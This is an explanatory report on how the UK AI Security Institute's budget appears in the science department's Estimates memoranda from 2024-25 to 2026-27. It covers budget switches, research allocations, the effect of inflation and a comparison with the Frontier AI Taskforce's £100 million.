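# UK AI Safety Institute funding in the science department's Estimates, 2024–2026

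## What are the Estimates, and where does the institute appear in them?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI systems and studies the risks they pose. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the Prime Minister announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024) dates the institute to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 in its annual report for 2023-24. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the science secretary announced the present name at the Munich Security Conference. The abbreviation stayed the same. Ten days later, the science secretary wrote to the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the new name better fitted the institute's concern with security risks, such as the use of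 AI to develop weapons, attack computer systems or commit fraud, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of DSIT rather than a separate public body, and its website describes it as a directorate of the department. It therefore has no annual request to Parliament of its own, although some quite small bodies do, including the Food Standards Agency and the Charity Commission. DSIT asks for AISI's money together with everything else it needs, in a request that came to more than £16 billion for 2026-27, so outsiders learn about AISI's share only where DSIT explains it.

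### The yearly cycle

The government needs Parliament's authority to spend, and the Estimates are its requests for that authority for each financial year, which runs from 1 April to 31 March. HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2024-25* (2024) sets out the process, which takes more than two years.

The funding cycle starts in the January or February before the financial year, when Parliament grants departments an advance so that they can keep paying their bills in the spring. The advance is normally 45 per cent of what Parliament has authorised for the year then in progress. Around the start of the financial year the Treasury presents the Main Estimates, one for each department, and Parliament normally approves them by about the middle of July. The following January or February, a department can use a Supplementary Estimate to ask for more money or to move what it has to other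 uses. After the year ends on 31 March, the department draws up accounts that compare what it actually spent, called the outturn, with what Parliament approved. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits the accounts, and they reach the Commons in the summer or autumn.

A single year can therefore have three different correct figures. For 2024-25, DSIT (2024) asked for £13,846.8 million of capital in its Main Estimate. In the Supplementary Estimate of February 2025, DSIT (2025) lowered this to £13,267.0 million, largely because EU research programmes, broadband building, AI computing and a new research agency needed less than planned. The outturn was about £13,157 million, based on the comparison in DSIT (2026) and adjusted for some cyber security work that had since moved into the department.

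### What Parliament votes on

Parliament votes on several totals for each department. The two relevant here are the Departmental Expenditure Limits (DEL), one for resource (day-to-day spending) and one for capital (investment). For 2026-27, DSIT (2026) sought £917.8 million in resource DEL and £15,209.2 million in capital DEL. Two more limits cover items that are hard to predict, such as exchange-rate losses on EU programmes, and another covers the cash the department may draw. Parliament also approves the "ambit", a legal description of what the money is for.

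If DSIT breaks one of these limits, it has to go back to Parliament for an Excess Vote, and the Treasury may cut its budget in later years. AISI has no such limit of its own. DSIT could spend more or less on the institute than it had planned without a vote in Parliament, as long as the department's totals held and the purpose fell within the ambit. Nor does AISI appear in any of the memoranda as a ring-fenced budget, meaning one whose savings a department can't use to fill gaps elsewhere without the Treasury's permission.

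DSIT writes the memoranda to explain its Estimates to the select committee that scrutinises it. They follow guidance from the House of Commons Scrutiny Unit that concentrates on large changes. In the 2025-26 Supplementary memorandum, for example, DSIT explained changes of more than 10 per cent and £10 million, changes of more than 5 per cent and £200 million, and anything significant or unusual. DSIT applies these tests to broad lines of spending that each cover many activities, so a small directorate's budget can rise or fall substantially without DSIT explaining why.

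### The terms

DSIT's explanations use a small vocabulary, and most of what the 2024-25 memoranda contain about AISI is unreadable without it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource budget (Resource DEL) | The limit on day-to-day spending, including running costs | DSIT pays from it for government digital services in live operation |
| Capital budget (Capital DEL) | The limit on investment, including research and development | DSIT made room for a £95 million payment on the Met Office's supercomputer |
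| Administration budget | The part of the resource budget that pays for running the department | DSIT received £58.7 million for Matrix, a programme to merge departments' back-office systems |
| Programme budget | The part of the resource budget that pays for what the department delivers | DSIT added £117.2 million for the Government Digital Service in 2026-27 |
| Subhead | A lettered line of the Estimate that groups many activities | DSIT put its broadband programmes under subhead H, "Building Digital UK" |
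| Switch | A reclassification between budget types, with no new money | DSIT moved £21.5 million for cloud computing from capital to resource |
| Budget cover transfer | A movement of spending authority from one department to another | DSIT took over £2.5 million from the Cabinet Office for emergency alerts |

According to HM Treasury, a department may move money between subheads on its own authority if it stays within the same limit, unless the sum is large relative to the whole Estimate or the spending is novel or contentious. It needs the Treasury's agreement to move money from programme to administration. The rules don't allow it to move money between resource and capital, so a department that wants to reclassify spending from one to the other has to change the limits through an Estimate.

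This probably explains why AISI appears in the Supplementary memorandum for 2024-25 at all. The sums were tiny by DSIT's standards, but they moved between separately controlled budgets, one from programme to administration and the other from administration to capital. An equally large change in the institute's spending within a single budget type could have gone unmentioned. A switch raises one budget and lowers another, so a reader who sees only the increase will mistake it for growth.

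### Why a researcher's pay can count as capital

Most of DSIT's capital spending is on research. The department defines capital spending as the creation or purchase of assets whose value lasts beyond the current year, and it includes research and development because the knowledge they produce stays useful after that year. It uses the Frascati definition of research, an international standard from the OECD, under which work counts if it is a systematic attempt to add to knowledge, whether the money buys a microscope or pays a salary.

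UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, distributes around £9 billion a year, much of it in grants to universities. In the Main Estimate memorandum for 2025-26, DSIT (2025) noted that UKRI held only capital budgets, and listed £2.3 million of lease and currency costs as a pressure because UKRI had no resource budget to cover them. The cost of the UK Space Agency's corporate staff, who run the office and do no research, also used to count as capital. It moved to the administration budget for 2026-27, as part of the reform that brought the agency into the core department.

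So a capital figure for AISI can include the pay of the scientists who test AI models and the institute's grants to outside researchers, as well as any equipment. Costs that DSIT does not class as research, such as some of the institute's management and support, may instead be in the resource budget, where no memorandum gives a total for AISI. The Space Agency's case also shows that comparisons over time can mislead, because the pay of the same people doing the same jobs can move from one budget to the other when the government reorganises.

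### The line that holds AI

Each item of spending in the Estimate must be listed under a single subhead, even when it serves several purposes. AI spending falls under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors". According to DSIT's February 2026 description, this subhead also covers broadband, a telecoms research fund, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. DSIT discussed AISI's funding under this subhead in both of its 2024-25 memoranda. The later memoranda give no subhead for the institute, though the description of this one still includes AI.

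The line's total is not a reliable guide, even a rough one, to AISI's budget. Between the Supplementary Estimate for 2025-26 and the Main Estimate for 2026-27, the line's capital rose 89 per cent, from £238.3 million to £451.1 million. DSIT attributed £150.3 million of the rise to its Digital Economy Unit, mainly for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to powerful computers, and for Sovereign AI, which buys stakes in start-up companies. Over the same period, AISI's research and development figure fell from £69.0 million to £60 million.

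The line's resource budget is no better a guide to the institute's funding. It fell by £48.4 million at the Main Estimate for 2025-26, which DSIT attributed partly to a new fee model for the Information Commissioner's Office, a change unrelated to AI. The budget for 2025-26 is also £108.4 million in the February 2026 memorandum but £88.3 million in the next one, because the Treasury had moved depreciation, the yearly loss in value of existing assets, out of this kind of budget.

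The line also doesn't contain all of DSIT's spending on AI. The department placed £40.5 million for AI Exemplars, a programme of AI trials in public services, under a different subhead, "Modernising and reforming the work of the Government Functions". The line can't be tracked from year to year by its letters, because they change. In its tables of both resource and capital limits, DSIT listed the line under F and K in the first memorandum, F and L in the next three, and C and H in the last.

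### The five memoranda

DSIT mentions AISI by name in only a few places. The table gives two dates for each memorandum because the gap between them can be long. The first is the day the department's most senior official approved the text, and it is the better guide to what DSIT knew when it wrote.

| Memorandum | Approved | Published on GOV.UK | Mention of AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2024-25 | 12 July 2024 | 14 August 2024 | Yes, in a note on rising capital spending |
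| Supplementary 2024-25 | 10 February 2025 | 1 April 2025 | Yes, in notes on switches |
| Main 2025-26 | 7 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | No |
| Supplementary 2025-26 | 2 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | Yes, in a table of research spending |
| Main 2026-27 | 27 April 2026 | 27 May 2026 | Yes, in a table of research spending |

A general election delayed the first memorandum into July. Officials finished the second four days before the institute was renamed, so it still uses the name AI Safety Institute, although it appeared on GOV.UK six weeks after the change. Members of Parliament could read the Main 2025-26 memorandum ten weeks before it appeared on GOV.UK, because the select committee published it on 20 May 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Estimate memoranda* page.

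DSIT later explained that it could not confirm its research budgets at the time of the 2025-26 Main Estimate because its internal planning was still going on, so AISI's absence from that memorandum does not mean that the institute had no money. DSIT held about £125 million of capital in a general line called "Capability" until it had decided where the money should go. The memorandum also lacks the table of research spending by organisation in which AISI later appears. DSIT included that table in the next two memoranda because the select committee had asked for it, and labelled it as context that "does not represent a firm spending commitment". The only annual figures for the institute in the series therefore come from outside the part of the Estimates on which Parliament votes.

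The fifth DSIT memorandum may be the last. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and moved its digital work to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). In October the AI Security Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. Whichever department is now responsible for AISI will probably have to explain its budget in the next Supplementary Estimate, due in early 2027. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October, five months after the fifth memorandum, so that Estimate would also be the first that could show any of the new money.

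## What do the 2024-25 memoranda say about the institute's money?

DSIT did not give AISI's total budget in either of its memoranda for 2024-25. It mentioned the institute's money three times, each time to explain why a larger budget had changed since an earlier Estimate. Readers cannot calculate the institute's total from these mentions because neither memorandum contains a starting figure for AISI.

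| Memorandum | Amount | Movement | New money for AISI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, July 2024 | £6.5 million | From other departments to DSIT's capital budget | Apparently |
| Supplementary, February 2025 | £4.9 million | From administration to capital | No |
| Supplementary, February 2025 | £16.2 million | From programme to administration, for AISI and a cyber security programme | No |

### Contributions from other departments

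In the Main Estimate memorandum, DSIT compared its plans for 2024-25 with its final budget for 2023-24. Capital for "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", the budget line that covers AI, rose by £64.1 million to £208.1 million. Most of the rise, £50.3 million, came from moving money between this line and the one for broadband. DSIT attributed £6.5 million to increased contributions to AISI from "several departments", £5.3 million to digital infrastructure and £3.5 million to a funding package for Northern Ireland.

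These four items add up to £65.6 million, £1.5 million more than the line's net increase. DSIT also mentioned some reductions without giving an amount, and they could account for the difference, but the list is probably still incomplete. HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2024-25 Main Supply Estimates* (2024) divides the line between the department's own spending, which includes AISI, and that of arm's-length bodies such as Ofcom. The department's part rose by £73.1 million and the other part fell by £9.0 million. If all four items belong to the department's part, as seems likely, DSIT left about £7.5 million of that part's increase unexplained, some of which could have gone to AISI.

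DSIT did not name the contributing departments. Elsewhere in the memorandum, it mentioned transfers from other departments to support the expert taskforce that the Prime Minister announced on 24 April 2023. It said in almost the same words that those transfers and the £6.5 million were meant to help the country build and adopt the next generation of safe AI. The contributions to AISI therefore appear to continue an arrangement that began with the Frontier AI Taskforce.

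HM Treasury's table of DSIT's plans doesn't list the contributors either. It gives totals for each subhead, with no line for AISI and no list of the transfers included. These two documents therefore don't show which departments provided the £6.5 million or how much each contributed.

### Who paid in 2023-24

The previous year's contributors are easier to find because a Supplementary Estimate lists each transfer separately. *Supplementary Estimates, 2023-24* has seven entries for money that DSIT received for the "Foundation Model Taskforce", an earlier name for the Frontier AI Taskforce.

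| Contributor | Resource (£m) | Capital (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Work and Pensions | – | 6.00 |
| HM Revenue and Customs | – | 4.00 |
| Security and intelligence agencies | – | 3.75 |
| Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | – | 2.00 |
| Department for Transport | 2.00 | – |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | 2.00 | – |
| Department for Culture, Media and Sport | 0.50 | – |
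| Total | 4.50 | 15.75 |

The two largest contributors run benefits and taxes, although the team is now known for testing dangerous capabilities. The taskforce's original plans may explain this. According to UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*, DSIT intended it to work on foundation models, which are AI systems trained on massive datasets, with an early focus on public services. The Supplementary Estimate still used the taskforce's name in early 2024, although it had already become AISI.

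The £20.25 million in the table is the closest figure to a baseline in the 2023-24 Supplementary Estimate, but it covers only transfers from other departments and leaves out whatever DSIT paid from its own budget. DSIT also gave up £10 million of the taskforce's capital that year through Budget Exchange, a Treasury scheme that lets departments surrender money they do not expect to spend and apply to have it back the following year. The £10 million was equal to nearly two-thirds of the capital received from other departments. DSIT did not list its return among the reasons for the line's growth in 2024-25.

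The 2023-24 figures also make the £6.5 million harder to interpret. Read literally, DSIT's wording means that other departments' capital contributions rose by £6.5 million, from £15.75 million in 2023-24 to £22.25 million in 2024-25. But DSIT may have meant that the new contributions totalled £6.5 million, which would be £9.25 million less than the year before.

It is also unclear what happened to the £4.5 million of resource contributions. In the Main Estimate memorandum, DSIT reported a net fall of £13.4 million in resource transfers from other departments into the line. That exceeds the net £11.9 million that such transfers added in the 2023-24 Supplementary Estimate, so the taskforce's resource money may have lapsed. If it did, and if the £6.5 million is an increase on the previous year, other departments' total support grew by only £2.0 million.

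### The switch from administration to capital

AISI next appears in the Supplementary Estimate memorandum of February 2025, which records that DSIT switched £4.9 million for the institute from administration to capital in order to "re-align cost classification". HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2024-25 Supplementary Estimates* (2025) gives the exact amount as £4,850,000, with one entry subtracting it from DSIT's resource budget and another adding it to capital. AISI's total budget did not change. DSIT had probably budgeted for some of the institute's work as a running cost and then decided that it counted as investment, most likely as research.

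A department that exceeds its administration budget faces an Excess Vote, even if its total resource spending is within the limit.

DSIT's presentation of the switch is confusing. It listed the £4.9 million among the main movements behind a £21.9 million increase in the line's resource budget, without a minus sign. Moving money out of administration lowers the resource budget, since administration is part of it. The other two items in the list were £13.4 million of transfers from other departments and £12.5 million of internal movements, both net increases. The arithmetic shows which way the AISI money went:

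- Subtracting the switch: 13.4 + 12.5 − 4.9 = £21.0 million
- Adding the switch: 13.4 + 12.5 + 4.9 = £30.8 million

Only the subtraction gives a figure close to £21.9 million. HM Treasury's list also includes £0.8 million of extra depreciation for the line, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining difference.

DSIT's figures for its administration budget point the same way. That budget rose by £163.9 million between the two Estimates, to £337.9 million. DSIT gave four reasons:

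- £58.7 million for Matrix, the back-office programme
- £49.1 million for the costs of setting up DSIT and correcting its starting budget
- £44.7 million that came with digital staff from the Cabinet Office
- £16.2 million from the switch that involved AISI and the cyber security programme

Together these come to £168.7 million, £4.8 million more than the actual rise. DSIT didn't explain the difference, but it almost exactly matches the amount AISI's switch took out of administration.

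The memorandum does not mention the capital side of the switch. The line's capital budget had fallen by only 3.5 per cent, too little for DSIT to have to explain it. HM Treasury's entries show much larger movements in the department's part of the line, where £156.1 million of capital came from elsewhere in DSIT and DSIT gave back £144.6 million that it no longer needed. DSIT also sent £23.9 million to the security and intelligence agencies "for AI", but HM Treasury does not connect that payment with AISI, so it should not be counted as the institute's money. The net result was a £7.6 million fall in capital in the department's part of the line, even though the switch had raised AISI's capital by £4.85 million.

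### The switch shared with a cyber security programme

The largest of the three sums is the least informative about AISI. Under administration costs, DSIT described a £16.2 million switch from programme to administration. It attributed this to a "long running agreement" to reallocate the budgets of AISI and the National Cyber Security Programme, which funds work on the country's cyber defences. In explaining the digital and media line, DSIT also mentioned a £16.2 million switch, but named only the cyber programme.

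The amounts match, so DSIT was almost certainly describing the same switch twice. It did not give AISI's share in either place, and the evidence is too weak to support an estimate. The share may have been small, which would explain why DSIT left the institute out of the shorter description. AISI was also only about 15 months old at the time, so a long-running agreement is more likely to have started with the cyber programme.

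DSIT presented the £16.2 million as the largest of the internal movements that had raised this line's resource budget by a net £12.5 million, but a switch from programme to administration within one line leaves the line's resource total unchanged. Both descriptions can be right if the money moved from another subhead's programme budget to this subhead's administration budget. DSIT did not say where the money came from.

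HM Treasury doesn't list the £16.2 million separately. It gives only the net result of all internal movements, an increase of £2.5 million for the department's part of the line and £10.0 million for the arm's-length bodies. AISI's share can't be worked out from those figures, because DSIT could have moved much larger sums in both directions.

### Why the sums do not make a budget

The three amounts add up to £27.6 million, but this isn't a meaningful total because it combines a contribution from other departments with two reclassifications, one of which mostly or partly concerns a different programme. It may also count some money twice. If AISI's share of the £16.2 million went into administration, DSIT could then have moved part of it to capital in the £4.85 million switch.

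The amounts that ended up in AISI's capital budget, £6.5 million and £4.85 million, add up to £11.35 million, but using only these amounts does not solve the problem because DSIT measured them from different starting points. It compared the contributions with the final 2023-24 budget, and the switch with the 2024-25 Main Estimate. DSIT could also have moved other money into or out of AISI's capital budget without naming the institute, as part of the much larger internal movements in the line.

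The entries are compatible with a wide range of budgets. An institute with either £20 million or £100 million for the year could have had all three movements. The safest inference is that AISI had at least £4.85 million of capital for 2024-25 after the switch, which is a very low minimum. However, a later DSIT memorandum shows no research spending for the institute in that year.

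## What did the institute receive for 2025-26 and 2026-27?

DSIT budgeted £69.0 million for AISI's research and development in 2025-26 and £60 million in 2026-27, according to the last two memoranda. These figures do not show what the institute actually spent. DSIT also published research allocations for 2025-26, which included £66 million for AISI (DSIT, 2025), and research plans to 2029-30, which included £60 million a year for AISI for four years (DSIT, 2025).

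| Published | Document | Year covered | AISI's research budget | Change reported by DSIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Research allocations | 2025-26 | £66 million | – |
| 30 October 2025 | Research plans | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60 million a year (£240 million in all) | – |
| 10 February 2026 | Supplementary Estimate memorandum | 2025-26 | £69.0 million | Up £3.0 million (4.5%) on the initial allocation |
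| 27 May 2026 | Main Estimate memorandum | 2026-27 | £60 million | Down £9.0 million (13.0%) on the 2025-26 Supplementary Estimate |

The 4.5 per cent rise is measured from £66 million, which is not a Main Estimate figure. DSIT's research budgets were still unconfirmed at the Main Estimate, so DSIT took the baseline for its February 2026 memorandum from the October 2025 plans, which repeat the £66 million figure from April.

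### Why the figure fell

The 13.0 per cent fall overstates the cut DSIT had planned, because DSIT compared its revised budget for 2025-26 with its initial budget for 2026-27. Its initial plan for 2026-27 was £6 million lower than its initial plan for 2025-26, a fall of 9.1 per cent. The other £3.0 million is money DSIT added during 2025-26 and has not so far added for 2026-27. DSIT explains only changes of more than 10 per cent in this table, so it would not have had to explain a 9.1 per cent fall.

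The same problem is more extreme for the Office for Life Sciences. DSIT originally planned £129 million for the office in 2025-26, but moved most of it to other organisations during the year. As a result, the office's research budget seems to grow by 1,084 per cent, from £22.3 million to £264 million. DSIT expected to make more such transfers in 2026-27.

DSIT did not explain AISI's extra £3.0 million, which was below the 10 per cent threshold. The money may have come from other departments, as some of the institute's funding had in earlier years. It may also have come from elsewhere in DSIT, which was using money freed up during the year to spend more on a group of smaller research programmes.

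DSIT explained the fall to £60 million only as "in line with the Spending Review settlement". This means that the reduction was planned, but it doesn't explain why. DSIT took the £60 million directly from the October 2025 plans, so the figure's appearance in May 2026 is not evidence that anyone had reconsidered the institute's needs since then.

### A flat budget to 2029-30

In the October plans, DSIT comments on AISI's money only once, in a footnote saying that it "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations" over the Spending Review period. DSIT was therefore planning for the institute to stay about the same size. It promised to look for opportunities to add money each year for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, but made no such promise for AISI.

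DSIT did not explain how £60 million could maintain operations that had a budget of £66 million the year before. Some of the 2025-26 spending may have been for one-off purchases, or DSIT may have expected other departments to contribute or planned to pay for some of the work from its resource budget.

Of the nine budget lines in the plans, only AISI's and the one for the UK's contribution to EU programmes fell in 2026-27. DSIT had specific reasons for the EU reduction, including the winding down of a scheme that had covered British researchers' grants. AISI's budget is also the only one that stays the same every year from 2026-27 to 2029-30, while ARIA's rises from £220 million to £400 million.

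DSIT describes these later figures as a guide and says it may move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and give more to those that do well. AISI's funding could therefore rise or fall without any change to the Spending Review settlement.

The £240 million total also predated the October plans. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would receive £240 million of the £2 billion set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for AI. Four months later, DSIT's press release *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* repeated the figure, as part of funding the Chancellor had already confirmed at the Spending Review. Both announcements cover the same money, so the second was not an increase, and adding them together would count the sum twice. Despite the press release's title, the funding it described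 gave AISI a lower annual budget than it had in 2025-26.

### What the research figures leave out

The £69.0 million and £60 million cover only research and development, and come from a table that DSIT added as context for the select committee. In *Correspondence to Permanent Secretary for Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for further information on 24 June 2025, after the Main Estimate and the Spending Review. The next memorandum included the table.

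DSIT (2026) said in its annual report for 2025-26 that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. Even if there were 200, £69.0 million would come to £345,000 each, so much of the money probably went on things other than pay, such as computing and grants to outside researchers.

It is unclear whether AISI also has a resource budget. It had some resource money in 2024-25, before the £4.85 million switch to capital, but DSIT gave no resource figure for AISI in its research allocations, its plans to 2029-30 or either of the last two memoranda. If AISI still has resource money, its full budget is larger than the research figure.

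The £240 million announced in June 2025 was probably all capital. AISI's research plans run for four years and add up to exactly that sum, and the Spending Review set capital budgets up to 2029-30 but resource budgets only up to 2028-29. If the sum was all capital, any resource funding would be extra, and the £240 million may not be the institute's total funding.

The wider budget line also gives little information about AISI's funding. Resource spending on "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors" rose by £59.5 million between the Supplementary Estimate for 2025-26 and the Main Estimate for 2026-27. DSIT explained £40.0 million of the increase, mostly by citing skills, cyber security and digital inclusion programmes, and did not mention AISI. Some of the remaining £19.5 million could have gone to the institute or to anything else in the line.

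The line's capital budget fits slightly better with what is known about AISI. DSIT listed increases of £218.3 million, but the total rose by only £212.8 million, so it must have left at least £5.5 million of reductions unlisted. AISI's £9.0 million fall could be one of them. That would be consistent with the institute's research money still being in this line, as it was in 2024-25, but other small changes could also explain the gap.

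### Was AISI "established" in 2025-26?

DSIT reported that AISI's research spending in 2025-26 was £69.0 million higher than in 2024-25, an increase of "100%". DSIT said this was because the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26" and so had no research spending the year before.

This is wrong as a description of the institute's history. AISI dates from November 2023, and DSIT mentioned its funding in both memoranda for 2024-25. *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, a 2024 government news story, already included an update on the institute's progress towards testing the most advanced AI systems. When DSIT announced the £66 million in April 2025, it called the money "continued investment".

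A likely explanation is that AISI got its own line in DSIT's research budget at the start of 2025-26, and someone described the new line as a new organisation. The figures are compatible with this inference. Subtracting the changes in the table from the 2025-26 budgets gives the 2024-25 spending for each line. The ten lines other than AISI's add up to £12,722.4 million, DSIT's total for that year. If DSIT counted any of AISI's 2024-25 work as research, the money must therefore be in one of those ten lines, most plausibly "Other DSIT programmes", a mixed group with spending of £624.2 million.

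DSIT may instead have classified none of AISI's 2024-25 work as research. This seems less likely because AISI was already testing models, especially as DSIT had switched some of its money to capital that year. The change of name in February 2025, six weeks before the new financial year, may have added to the confusion.

In either case, the £69.0 million increase does not measure growth. A percentage rise cannot be calculated from zero, and the zero probably reflects how DSIT arranged its accounts. The table cannot show whether the institute's research budget grew, shrank or stayed the same between 2024-25 and 2025-26.

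### AISI's share of research spending, and the effect of inflation

AISI receives a very small part of DSIT's research budget, and that part is shrinking:

- 2025-26: £69.0 million of £13,587.1 million, or 0.51 per cent
- 2026-27: £60 million of £14,056 million, or 0.43 per cent

If AISI had kept its 2025-26 share, it would have about £71.4 million in 2026-27. The total includes the UK's contribution to EU programmes, which can change a lot from year to year with the timing of payments. Without that contribution, AISI's share falls by a similar amount, from 0.60 to 0.50 per cent.

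Inflation will further reduce the value of a flat £60 million. We can infer a rough rate from *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) by the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding. Based on the inflation forecasts of the time, the analysis described UKRI's budget as broadly flat in real terms in the later years of the plans. That budget rises by about 2 per cent a year in 2028-29 and 2029-30, so the forecasts must have been close to 2 per cent.

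With inflation of 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026-27:

60 ÷ 1.02³ = 56.5

This is a loss of £3.5 million, or 5.8 per cent, in the final year, and about £7 million over the three years from 2027-28. To keep its value, the budget would have to reach £63.7 million by 2029-30. Compared with the £69.0 million of 2025-26, the budget in 2029-30 would be about 20 per cent lower in real terms, mostly because of the cut in 2026-27 rather than inflation.

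These estimates use an implied rate, not the GDP deflators, the official measure of inflation for public spending. The true loss may be larger. The government said in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) that the conflict in the Middle East and the war in Ukraine had pushed up costs. If inflation were 3 per cent a year, the £60 million would be worth £54.9 million by 2029-30, a loss of 8.5 per cent.

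DSIT's overall research budget was meant to grow in real terms over the same four years, so the decline in the institute's funding does not simply reflect a general cut to research funding.

### Changes since May 2026

The July 2026 reorganisation separated AISI from most of its old department. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, the minister Ruth Anderson told peers that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI would go to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's website still listed it under DSIT in October, so either the move was incomplete or the site was out of date.

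Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, had asked for reassurance that AISI could keep its momentum during the change, which he expected to take 12 months. Computer Weekly reported that Anderson replied by pointing to the new role of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who would attend Cabinet. Anderson also confirmed that UKRI's £9.22 billion research budget would continue, but the article mentions no similar assurance about AISI's £60 million.

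When the government's cyber security teams moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, DSIT took over their budget in the next Supplementary Estimate and restated its figures for earlier years. If AISI's move is handled the same way, the Supplementary Estimates of early 2027 could show how much money went with it, including any resource budget. But AISI might also disappear from the research table, which the science committee requested from a department that no longer exists.

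The £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 could be a much larger change. It equals two years of the existing research budget and is far more than the estimated loss to inflation. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) includes it among the measures in the Budget of 28 October. The Treasury called the money "additional" but did not say which years it covers or how much of it is capital.

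The effect on AISI's annual budget depends on those details. If the £120 million is all for research and the government spreads it evenly over the three years from 2027-28, AISI would have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. Spread over five years, the same money would add £24 million a year. Some of it could arrive in 2026-27, which would make the £60 million figure for that year out of date.

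The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Its work is similar to AISI's, but Koopman describes it as a new unit and does not link its funding to the institute, so the £40 million should not be added to the £120 million. The government is planning another spending review, which could replace the £60 million a year for the later part of the period.

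## How do the figures compare with the Taskforce's £100 million?

AISI's £60 million for 2026-27 is 40 per cent less than the £100 million the government announced for the Frontier AI Taskforce, but 20 per cent more than half that amount. Which comparison is fairer depends on how many years the £100 million covered and how much of it was for the safety work that AISI took over. The official documents of 2023 don't make either clear.

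### What the money was for

The Prime Minister and the science secretary announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* called it "initial start-up funding" for a team that would help Britain develop and use foundation models. The team would invest in infrastructure for these models and in buying AI for public services, partly to create opportunities for British companies. The government expected the first public service pilots within six months, and suggested that AI could speed up medical diagnosis and free teachers from routine work.

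Safety was also an aim, mainly to win the trust of businesses and the public so that they would adopt the technology. But the government specified only two uses for the money, infrastructure and public services.

Ministers soon gave safety more weight. When the investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June, the Prime Minister spoke of building leadership in "AI safety and development", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September, the government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement to Parliament, set the team three tasks: safety research, strengthening the country's AI capability and finding uses for advanced AI in the public sector.

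Some later descriptions of the £100 million mention only safety. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the money was meant to help put the UK at the forefront of AI safety research. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out plans for AISI, cites the same sum as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. Anyone who relies on these descriptions will probably overestimate how much of the money was for safety research.

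### Which years it covered

The April announcement does not specify which years the money was for. The best evidence is DSIT's reference in the policy paper to the taskforce's "2024 to 2025 funding". This almost certainly means the financial year 2024-25, since the government writes financial years this way on its web pages, including in the title of DSIT's latest Main Estimate memorandum. The taskforce also received money from other departments in 2023-24, so it had funding in at least two financial years.

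The £100 million most likely covered two years as well, because the spending review then in force set budgets only up to 2024-25 and DSIT made a separate promise about later years. But none of these documents states the period outright or divides the sum between the years, so £50 million a year is an assumption.

An equal split is also not very likely, because the taskforce spent much of 2023-24 setting itself up. Hogarth arrived almost three months into the financial year, and the government was still announcing the first research appointments in September. DSIT's most senior official told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December that about 120 people worked in the department's dedicated AI teams (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Even if all of them had worked for AISI for a full year at £150,000 each, they would have cost only £18 million.

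Large early contracts, such as those for computing, could have brought the first year's spending closer to £50 million. However, DSIT gave up £10 million of the taskforce's capital that year, which suggests that spending was slower than planned. If the £100 million did cover two years, more of it was probably for 2024-25 than for 2023-24.

### How the government divided the taskforce

On 2 November 2023 the taskforce became AISI, which took over its safety research and testing of AI systems, together with the research team, the chair and the advisory board. Markson (2023) reported the next day, in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, that the taskforce's work on finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities stayed in DSIT as policy functions.

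DSIT did not say in the policy paper how it would divide the money. The public service share is especially hard to trace because spending on AI in public services could have come from several budgets. The government was also creating the Incubator for AI, a team that helps departments use the technology. The Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office led it at first, and it moved to DSIT in July 2024.

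How the £100 million was divided could change the comparison a lot. If half was for public services and national capability, safety work would have had £50 million, or an average of £25 million a year over two years, and AISI's £60 million would be 2.4 times that yearly average. There is no evidence that half is the right share, but if any of the money was for other work, a comparison with the full £100 million makes AISI's budget look too small.

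### What the government promised in November 2023

The government described its commitment to AISI differently in three documents published or sent on 2 November. In the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the Prime Minister committed to investing in AI safety for the rest of the decade. The release gives no amount or condition.

DSIT was more specific in the policy paper, promising AISI "a continuation of the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount" until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". DSIT did not say who would judge whether AISI still needed the money, or how often.

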